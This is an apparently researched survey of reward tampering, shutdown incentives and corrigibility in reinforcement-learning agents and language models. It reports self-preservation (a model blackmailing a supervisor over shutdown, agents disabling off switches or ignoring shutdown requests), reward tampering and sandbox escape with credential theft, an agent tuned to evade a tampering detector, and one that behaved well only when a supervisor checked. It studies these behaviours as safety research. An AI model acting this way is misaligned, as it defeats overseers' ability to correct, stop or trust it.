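*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. It illustrates reward-function tampering with a small grid containing rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds in the goal area, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent crosses the user's tile, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1.

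The analysis uses causal diagrams like the one in the proof about MONA. An agent can have an instrumental incentive to influence something only if a causal chain runs from the agent's action, through that thing, to the agent's reward. Such a chain does not guarantee the incentive.

| Agent | Chain to examine | Behaviour in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises the rewards it will receive | action → later reward function → later reward | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
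| Uses its present function and plans around changes | action → later reward function → later action → later state → score under the present function | Avoids the user and the two tiles, and collects rocks |
| Uses its present function and ignores changes | action → later state → score under the present function | Lets the user correct it, and collects diamonds |

The idea of scoring the future with the present function goes back at least to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who designed agents that could change any part of their own code. If a new function would give a reward of 10 for doing nothing, an agent that scores the future this way would have no reason to adopt it for that reward, because the resulting future would contain no items. Nor would it have reason to take Nayebi's REWIRE action merely because later rewards would be larger.

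An agent with no motive to rewrite its reward function can still have a motive to resist correction. Its later actions will follow whatever function it has at the time. If it foresees this, it has a reason to protect its present function, even when that function is a mistake and the user is trying to fix it.

An agent that ignores changes to its reward function plans as if it would always have its present one. It does not consider a later reward function when choosing actions, so it has no reason to prevent or cause a correction. After a correction, it follows the new function.

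The button example shows the difference if the operator redirects the machine instead of turning it off. Suppose that before step 2 the operator rewrites the reward function with probability 1/2, so that the machine makes bolts from then on. If the machine chooses *Block*, it makes nothing at step 1 and prevents the rewrite.

| How the machine plans | Work | Block | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the rewrite | 2.5 | 3 | Block |
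| As if no rewrite could happen | 4 | 3 | Work |

The second row has the same values that utility indifference produced, but without compensation. It also has the same weakness as indifference, because a machine would destroy the operator's access to its reward function if doing so gained it a tenth of an item.

A machine that ignores changes to its reward function still disables the original button. That button turns the machine off, which changes the state of the world but not the function. Disabling it therefore still keeps the machine on, which leads to more items. This design would help the operator only if they shut the machine down by giving it a function that rewards turning itself off, as in the model of Soares and colleagues.

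Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two designs depends on whether it is more important to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. An agent that ignores future changes when it plans can also waste effort. For example, it may push rocks into the goal area for several steps, then push them out again after a correction.

For both designs, these results assume that the reward function scores only states and affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If other people could inspect the function, for example, an agent might rewrite it to convince them that it would cooperate. For an agent that plans around changes, the results also assume that the function carries no information about the world. Otherwise the agent might alter the function to see how the user reacted.

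Everitt and colleagues consider another remedy, in which the agent learns the intended function from what the user does and cannot influence what it should expect to learn. An agent that knows the user is trustworthy goes to the user as soon as possible to learn, much as the robot in the off-switch game has a reason to wait. But the incentive to learn might lead the agent to interrogate the user forcefully. The agent may also dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative if its assumptions about people are wrong. The researchers suggest making such an agent ignore possible changes to its learning process, so the user can still replace the process if it goes wrong.

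### Tampering with the inputs

Rigging the counter leaves the reward function unchanged but falsifies its input. If the function gives a reward of 1 for each unit shown on the counter, the present function assigns 10 to a future reading of 10, even if the reading is false. Judging the future by the present function therefore does nothing to stop a machine from rigging its counter.

In a second version of the grid, the agent sees only four nearby tiles, and it can attach pictures of diamonds to its view by visiting certain places. A reward function that counts visible diamonds also rewards the pictures. If the agent navigates with the same camera, covering it with pictures blocks useful information, which weakens the incentive to do so. If the reward function has a separate camera, the agent can cover that one without losing any information.

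A reward function over whole action-observation histories can make any behaviour optimal. Everitt and colleagues point out that it could therefore reward only a sequence of actions that reliably does the task, if one exists. In the grid, the sequence is one step up, one step right, and then stopping, which designers could program directly.

Their more practical solution follows Hibbard and bases the reward on the agent's beliefs, but these can be hard to interpret. A model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1) before retraining and as (0.1, 0.9) afterwards. A fixed reward function would then reward the opposite behaviour. An agent that accounts for such changes when it plans therefore has a reason to protect its model from retraining, while an agent that ignores them does not. Either agent must sometimes observe something that reveals whether it has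 done the task. If the machine's only evidence about its stock were the counter, its beliefs could not track the items.

### Feedback from a person the agent can influence

An agent can also raise its reward by influencing the person who supplies it. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical personal assistant trained on its user's satisfaction. The assistant could learn to make the user's preferences easier to satisfy, or to encourage a habit of giving high ratings.

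An agent that learns from approval and has a discount of 0 will still take a single action that raises its own score, as a MONA agent will. *Decoupled approval* removes this incentive by scoring a separately drawn action instead of the one the agent takes. In state s, the agent independently draws two actions from its current policy π, one to carry out and a second, k, to ask the supervisor about. It learns only from the supervisor's answer about k.

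The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount, c, to whatever answer arrives. Let δ(s, k) be the supervisor's true approval, and let g(k) be the direction in which training must adjust the policy to make k more likely. The average update is then

E[(δ(s, k) + c) · g(k)] = E[δ(s, k) · g(k)] + E[c] · E[g(k)].

The last term factors this way because the action that causes the tampering is independent of k. Its second factor, E[g(k)], is always 0 because the probabilities of all the actions must still add up to 1. The corruption therefore does not change the average update.

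Suppose true approval is 1 for Work and 0 for Rig, rigging adds 10 to the next score, and the machine currently takes each action half the time. If the machine is scored on the action it takes, Rig scores 10 and Work scores 1. With decoupling, the extra 10 is added half the time whichever action the question is about, so Work averages 6 and Rig averages 5.

If rigging raised the score only for questions about rigging, Rig would average 5 and Work would average 1, so decoupling would fail. An agent that persuaded its supervisor to approve of manipulation would raise the score in this way. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption excludes many realistic kinds of corruption, and that learning is impossible if the corruption can take any form.

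In the simulated 3D world used to test the method, an agent collects apples and receives feedback through a pair of movable blocks. The distance between them sets the value of the feedback, so the agent can tamper with it by pushing the blocks.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
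| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing ordinary rewards with approval, and decoupling reduced tampering to the rate of an agent with incorruptible rewards. As in MONA's Camera Dropbox test, the approval scores came from a network that had already learned the task. In this experiment, the network had learned it from the true rewards.

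The detector illustrates the problem with penalising particular actions. It caught every episode of tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. The agent that had trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the detector.

### Experiments that changed what was rewarded

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) came closest to testing the distinction between a signal and what it measures. *Wireheading* is an older name for tampering with one's own reward, after experiments in which rats stimulated their own brains through electrodes. Two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, did simple tasks under three conditions. In the first, the model graded its own answers from 0 to 1, and the grade was its reward. In the second, it still graded its answers,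 but its reward was the true score. In the third, a control, it gave no grades and was rewarded with the true score.

When Llama's own grades determined its reward for summarising news articles, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control group. Self-grades for summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by 0.55 when they did not, so much of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence. The incentive had a clearer effect on classifying film reviews, where self-grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.20 with the incentive and did not exceed it without. Mistral reached 0.75 accuracy on arithmetic even while inflating its grades, so tampering did not always replace doing the task.

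The true score was also a signal, but the models could not alter it. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a model can alter its signal, but does not show that the other models came to value good summaries for their own sake.

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) reports a similar comparison with small reinforcement learning agents that had to fetch a key and open a door. On top of the task reward, the agents earned a reward for relieving artificial needs, such as a need to explore. In some runs, they could also tamper with the reward function's input by pressing a button that reset the needs to zero, which earned them the reward for relief.

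Relief could earn at most 0.75 in an episode, and completing the task could always earn more in the 200 layouts Metoyer checked. The best behaviour was to press the button once or twice and still complete the task. Yet the agents learned the task in only 2 of 80 runs with the button, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In one matched comparison, agents succeeded in 11 of 20 runs with the task reward alone and in 1 of 20 with the added signal and the button. With a penalty of 0.01 per press, they succeeded in 3 of 20 runs, and with a penalty of 0.1 they succeeded in every run.

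An analysis of optimal policies would have predicted that tampering would do almost no harm here, but the button stopped the agents from learning the task.

### Language models that learned to cheat

Most recent work on larger models has kept the reward fixed and studied what models learn from cheating on it. Anthropic reported in 2024 that a model trained on milder forms of misbehaviour, such as flattery and altering a checklist, sometimes edited its own reward function without being trained to. A commenter on the forum post *Sycophancy to subterfuge* read the samples and judged most of them much more benign than this sounds, because the file contained a function that always returned −10 and the model typically noticed, correctly, that it looked wrong.

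Later results are harder to explain that way. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model knowledge of ways to cheat and then trained it on real coding environments from Anthropic. The model learned to cheat in those environments, and this led to serious misbehaviour in other settings.

Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. In simulated security tests, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function. Before this training, the model never made unauthorised attacks. This comparison is good evidence that the training caused the behaviour, but it does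 not test the effect of changing what the reward scored.

Cheating rates in ordinary use are weak evidence about such a model. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. But Qi and colleagues found that their model looked aligned whenever a test had no clear grader or no harmful way to get a high reward.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, varied what models believed about the reward. They trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership valued finishing the task. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise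 to a supervisor.

| Version of OpenAI's o3, without safety training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

A model that followed the leadership would have shown the opposite pattern. The late version acted on what it thought the grader would reward, and further training strengthened this tendency. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. These models responded to the signal as the theory describes, even though nobody varied the reward during the o3 training.

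Ring and Orseau's argument suggests that a model of this kind might also try to survive. Qi and colleagues looked for self-preservation and for reward seeking beyond the current episode and found no evidence of either, which fits an agent with per-episode myopia. But their model repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring that interfered with cheating on a task.

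## From the reward used in training to the behaviour of trained systems

Theorems about optimal agents describe what an agent that maximises a given reward function would do. When developers train a neural network, an algorithm instead uses the reward function to adjust the network after each attempt at a task, so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. The finished network may never receive a reward again, and there is no guarantee that it will act to maximise the reward used to train it.

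Suppose developers train the machine in the button example with a reward of 1 per item, in a setting where it can only make items or stand idle and the counter is always accurate. Training could produce any of the machines below. All would work at every step during training and earn the maximum reward, but they would behave differently once they could also choose Disable, Press or Rig.

| What the machine learned | Choice at step 1 |
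|---|---|
| To seek the most items over the whole task | Disable |
| To seek the highest total on the counter | Rig |
| To seek an item at the present step | Work |
| A habit of making an item whenever it can | Work |

The training reward has the same domain in every row. A learned goal has its own domain and horizon, and these determine the machine's incentives around the shutdown button.

### Reward as a training signal and reward as a goal

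In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argued that reinforcement learning will not usually produce an agent that cares mainly about its reward. Turner calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward, as the machine that chooses Rig does.

In one of Turner's examples, a person trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments, the robot's network is processing rubbish and bins, so training strengthens routines for recognising rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later finds out that the button produces the reward, it still has no established motive to press it. It may have a reason not to, since pressing the button would train it to press buttons, and it would then put less rubbish in the bin. For the same reason, an agent that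 judges the future by its present reward function avoids rewriting that function.

Training selects for high reward, but Turner argues that this does not favour agents that seek reward over agents that seek something else that always accompanies it. If an agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favours seeking the reward, the goal and red objects equally.

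Turner also argues that the standard convergence theorems do not show that real agents will learn an optimal policy. The theorems guarantee one only if the agent keeps trying every action, and a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself. In the button example, the push towards Disable depends on how often the machine tries it. Under a common training rule, the average push towards an action equals its current probability times the amount by which its return exceeds the agent's average return. If the machine chooses each of the three original actions a third of the time, the push towards Disable is about 0.39. If it chooses Disable once in a thousand attempts and otherwise works, the push is about 0.0005. If it never tries Disable, the push is zero, and the machine goes on working although Disable has the higher return.

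Paul Christiano disagreed in a comment on the essay. He argued that a policy of choosing whatever seems likely to be rewarded tends to earn more than a policy of trying to complete the task, so training should come to favour the reward-seeking policy. He added that limited exploration would not prevent this unless the reward matched the task perfectly in practice. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, pointed out that an AI trained on human ratings can almost always do slightly better by working out which action will get the highest rating. Similarly, if the machine's counter sometimes missed small items, a machine that sought high readings would make large items and outscore a machine that sought to make items. Steven Byrnes replied that an agent which already cared about the task, and understood its situation, might avoid experiences that would change what it cared about. But Byrnes would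 have preferred Turner to make the weaker claim that agents won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward.

Turner has since withdrawn one of the original arguments, which assumed that an agent would learn about rewards only after acquiring other goals, as people do. A language model's training text discusses rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen reasoning about them from the start. In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner considers reward optimisers more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce one spontaneously. Turner classes most of the cheating seen in language models, such as writing the expected test answers into a program, as an unintended way of doing the task rather than an attempt to raise the reward for its own sake. A commenter doubted that the distinction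 is so clear, citing an AI that was told to minimise a program's running time and overwrote the timer so that it returned zero.

The evidence has moved towards Christiano's view. Højmark and colleagues found that the versions of o3 they tested sided with the grader more strongly as training went on. This is a weaker property than being a reward optimiser in Turner's sense, because a model can try to please its grader without trying to take control of the reward signal.

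Training performance alone cannot show what motivates a trained system. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* observes that an AI that pursues reward, one with a collection of context-dependent habits and one with an almost arbitrary long-term goal could all earn high reward in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* explains that reward seeking is still a natural guess because it is a simple goal, and an agent that has it does not need to work out why high reward would serve some other purpose. The same reasons also support several similar goals.

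### How the learning rule treats an interruption

Two learning algorithms can produce agents that respond differently to an off switch, even with the same reward function. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, the operator has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so trying to fetch a box earns only 0.5 on average. The robot may therefore learn to stay indoors, although the operator wanted it to fetch boxes and stepped in only to protect it.

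Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to make the interruption a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour instead of an event in its environment. When the operator presses the button, a separate policy temporarily chooses the robot's actions. They call an agent *safely interruptible* if its own policy approaches the one that would be optimal without further interruptions, however operators interrupt it during learning. The interruptions must sometimes fail at first, because an agent that operators always stopped in the same place could never learn what lay beyond it, but their probability of success can approach 1 as learning continues.

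Whether an algorithm has this property depends on how it estimates the value of what comes next. After an action that earns r and leads to state s′, Q-learning moves its estimate for that action towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over all the actions a′ available in s′. Another standard algorithm, Sarsa, uses the value of the next action that is actually carried out:

r + γ · Q(s′, a′).

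If the operator has replaced the agent's next action with a worse one, Sarsa includes the loss in its estimate and Q-learning does not. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. In their Sarsa example, γ is 0.5 and the agent can get a reward of 0.9 per step where nobody interrupts it, for a discounted total of 1.8. A route that would give 1 per step is worth 2 without interruptions but at most 1.75 if the operator interrupts at least half the time, so Sarsa learns to avoid it. *Safe Sarsa*, a small modification, fixes this by drawing the next action in its update, a′, from the agent's own policy, even when the operator has made the agent do something else.

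In the button example, the result also depends on how the designers represent a press. They can make it move the machine to an off state where every action earns 0, or they can leave it out of the state description and replace the machine's commands with "stand idle" for the rest of the task. The table gives the values of Work and Disable that each algorithm would learn.

| What a press does | Q-learning: Work, Disable | Sarsa: Work, Disable |
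|---|---|---|
| Moves the machine to an off state | 2.5, 3 | 2.5, 3 |
| Replaces its commands | 4, 3 | 2.5, 3 |

When commands are replaced, Q-learning attributes the missing items to standing idle. It still values the rest of the task at 3, because making items would have been the best action at each step, so the machine chooses Work. Utility indifference produced the same values through compensation, and both methods share a weakness when disabling the button brings a small gain.

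Whether an algorithm ignores changes to its actions depends on the equation that its final estimates satisfy, and in particular on whether the changed actions enter that equation. Earlier researchers had suggested that it depends on whether the algorithm is *on-policy*, meaning that it learns the value of the policy it is following, as Sarsa does. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) gives a counterexample, using environments in which the action carried out can differ, for any reason, from the one the agent chose. *Virtual Sarsa*, a version of Sarsa that makes the same correction as Safe Sarsa, is on-policy and still ignores the changes.

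They also tested *evolution strategies*, which vary whole policies and favour those that earn the most reward. Because selection depends only on total reward, any effect an interruption has on that total can influence which policies are favoured. In one test, an agent on a grid could disable an off switch that might otherwise stop it. In another, the agent chose between a simulated task and a real one, each with a flaw it could exploit for an extra point. Before letting the agent act on the real task, a supervisor ran its policy in the simulation. If the agent exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task and the agent received a reward of −3.

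| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Choice of task | In the simulation | In the real task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Real | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it and gets −3 |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Real | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it and gets −3 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | Simulated | Exploits the flaw | Would try to exploit it |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | Real | Behaves honestly | Exploits it and gets 3 |

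Evolution strategies received the most reward by producing an agent that behaved well only when the supervisor was checking. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low scores, because their failures make the flaw in the reward obvious.

An agent that ignores interference with its actions also ignores damage to itself. In a third test, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but doing so made many of its later moves random. Agents trained with Q-learning or Virtual Sarsa drank it, while agents trained with the two methods that led them to disable the off switch did not. Designers can get the right behaviour in both cases by treating the operator's interruptions as replaced actions and drunkenness as part of the environment, but they have to decide case by case which treatment to use.

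The convergence proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa apply to small environments in which the agent keeps trying every action in every state indefinitely, the condition that Turner finds unrealistic. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker form of safe interruptibility for an ideal agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment. They leave open whether safe interruptibility extends easily to policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly and are used in most reinforcement learning of language models. They also note that scheduled interruptions may need a different solution, because an agent that is interrupted at 2 a.m. every night should prepare for the interruption rather than act as if it will never happen.

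### Goals that training leaves open

Training cannot distinguish between goals that lead to the same behaviour in every training situation. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar ask what such goals imply about shutdown. They assume that the agent learns some reward function on states, which may differ from the one its developers used. Their *training-compatible goal set* contains every such function that makes the agent's trained behaviour optimal in the states it visited during training. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the set includes both a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

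If the agent is in an unfamiliar state where one action shuts it down, and it cannot reach any state from training from there, then training does not constrain the rewards of the states it can reach. Swapping two of these rewards therefore gives another function in the set. The proof swaps the reward of the off state with that of a *recurrent state*, which the agent can keep returning to.

Let V be the expected number of visits to the recurrent state, with later visits discounted. The off state counts only once. If shutdown is optimal, then

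r(off) ≥ V · r(recurrent).

If shutdown is optimal before the swap, V is above 1 and rewards are not negative, then the off state must have the higher reward. After the swap, the agent can collect that higher reward V times by staying on, or the lower one once by shutting down, so it stays on. For example, with γ = 0.9 and a state that the agent can enter at once and never leave, V is 10. If that state is worth 1 and being off is worth 12, the agent gets 12 by shutting down and 10 by staying on. After the swap, it gets 1 by shutting down and 120 by staying on.

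The counting theorem described earlier implies that, with n suitable recurrent states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in the set favour avoiding shutdown or are indifferent. The number of suitable states grows with the discount factor γ. At γ = 0.9, a state where the agent can stay forever qualifies if the agent can reach it within 22 steps. At γ = 0, no state qualifies, because the agent can count at most one visit.

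The result depends on rewards being non-negative. If the recurrent state is worth −1 and being off is worth −5, shutdown has the higher total, −5 against −10. After the swap it still has the higher total, −1 against −50. Some of the swaps would also stop working if the agent received the value of being off at every later step, as in the button example.

Thorstad again objects to predicting behaviour by counting goals. Krakovna and Kramar conclude that shutdown avoidance is likely by assuming that training is equally likely to produce any goal in the set, as if nothing learned in familiar states carried over to new ones. Thorstad replies that trained models learn general features, such as what theft is, so a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never encountered one. A model might similarly learn to honour shutdown requests and continue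 to do so in unfamiliar situations.

The objection is strong, but generalising from training does not by itself favour shutdown. The CoinRun agent generalised well from what it had learned, which was to reach the end of the level. A machine that has learned to value items could likewise still pursue that goal when it first encounters a button. Thorstad accepts a more modest claim close to the theorem, that models may encounter few shutdown requests in training and would be safer if they encountered more.

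Gunter and colleagues treat the language model as a fixed policy, so they don't have to assume which goal it learns. The states are numerical representations of the text the model reads, and the actions are the pieces of text it can produce. They prove a limit on how quickly the probability of not shutting down can rise as the situation changes slightly from one in which the model is known to shut down. This result needs no reward function, but it covers only small changes, whereas Krakovna and Kramar's agent meets entirely new states.

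### Tests on language models

Thorstad reviews the best-known experiments. In one, Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. This threat corresponds to Prevent in Thornley's model.

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems, which the models fetched one at a time with a command. Partway through, each model learned that using the command again would run a script to shut it down. Thorstad reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 avoided the shutdown and went on to later problems in 88 to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when a clearer instruction told it to comply even if this interfered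 with its task. The rate fell to 2% when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over everything else.

In 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda eliminated resistance to shutdown in three leading models by also explaining that complying meant continuing to use the command. According to Thorstad, resistance also disappeared when the models were told that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. An agent that wanted to survive would have had more reason to resist after hearing this. The result fits better with models that were trying to finish their assignment and had not understood that the shutdown took priority. It is less reassuring about Grok 4, which often carried on despite being told to comply.

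Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, ran a much larger experiment in which the models could check who was asking. They inserted a shutdown request into records of AI agents at work and let a model respond. The model could stop, postpone stopping, refuse, or ask for verification of the request's digital signature. They tested seven models on six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 tasks or sessions, for 63,000 tests in all.

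Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and 1.4% on SWE-chat (real developers' sessions). Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any model, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench 2. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 did not exceed 0.3% on any set.

In another version, the request was plain text, with no trusted operator and no signature to check. In a third version, the researchers hid a request in a file or query result that the model would read during its task. A model should ignore such a request, since anyone could have planted it.

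| Model, on Terminal-Bench 2 | Non-compliance with verification | Non-compliance without it | Stops caused by 32 planted requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Fable 5 complied with every request it could verify, ignored 23% of those it could not verify, and obeyed only one planted request. That looks like caution about unverified text rather than attachment to staying on. Gemini complied with nearly all genuine requests but also obeyed most of the planted ones, so a low rate of non-compliance does not always show good judgement.

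Doubt cannot explain every case, because some models confirmed the signature and still did not stop. This accounted for 60.8% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat. Biyani and colleagues used another model to classify the reasons that the non-compliant responses gave:

| Stated reason, % of non-compliant responses | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request seems suspicious | 7.8 | 38.6 | 20.7 |
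| The task comes first | 12.0 | 22.0 | 25.8 |
| The task is nearly finished | 14.4 | 5.4 | 8.0 |
| Agrees to stop but chooses "postpone" | 1.8 | 0.0 | 18.5 |
| Treats the request as a deadline | 4.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| No reason given | 52.1 | 23.9 | 9.1 |
| Other | 7.8 | 9.3 | 17.1 |

The fourth row suggests that nearly a fifth of the apparent resistance on SWE-chat came from models that agreed to stop but picked the wrong action. The fifth row includes a response from Kimi, which had been warned that its budget was almost used up and told to stop. It wrote that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start of the record to 1.2% near the end, as more responses said the task was almost done. On all three sets, models were most likely to stop when the request said the task had been cancelled, which left them nothing to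 finish.

These patterns suggest that much of the resistance comes from a goal of finishing the task, but they do not establish what goals the models had. A stated reason may not be the real one, and many responses gave no reason. A model might respond to a shutdown request by running the next command because it follows its user's instructions too literally, because it treats the request as possibly forged, or because it learned in training to seek completed tasks. Biyani and colleagues gave every model its goal in the prompt, so they could not detect a goal of its own that it might pursue elsewhere. An agent that persuaded its operator never to request a shutdown would also score as fully compliant.

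The differences between models also cannot be attributed to the domain of a training reward. Qwen and Fable 5 differ in data, size, training methods and whatever their developers rewarded, and none of these shutdown tests varied the reward while holding the rest fixed. A direct test would be to train copies of one model on the same tasks, rewarding one copy for the final result, another for each approved step and a third for its whole history, and then give each copy a chance to influence its own shutdown. The DReST experiments on language models come closest because they changed the training reward, but those models had no working off switch.
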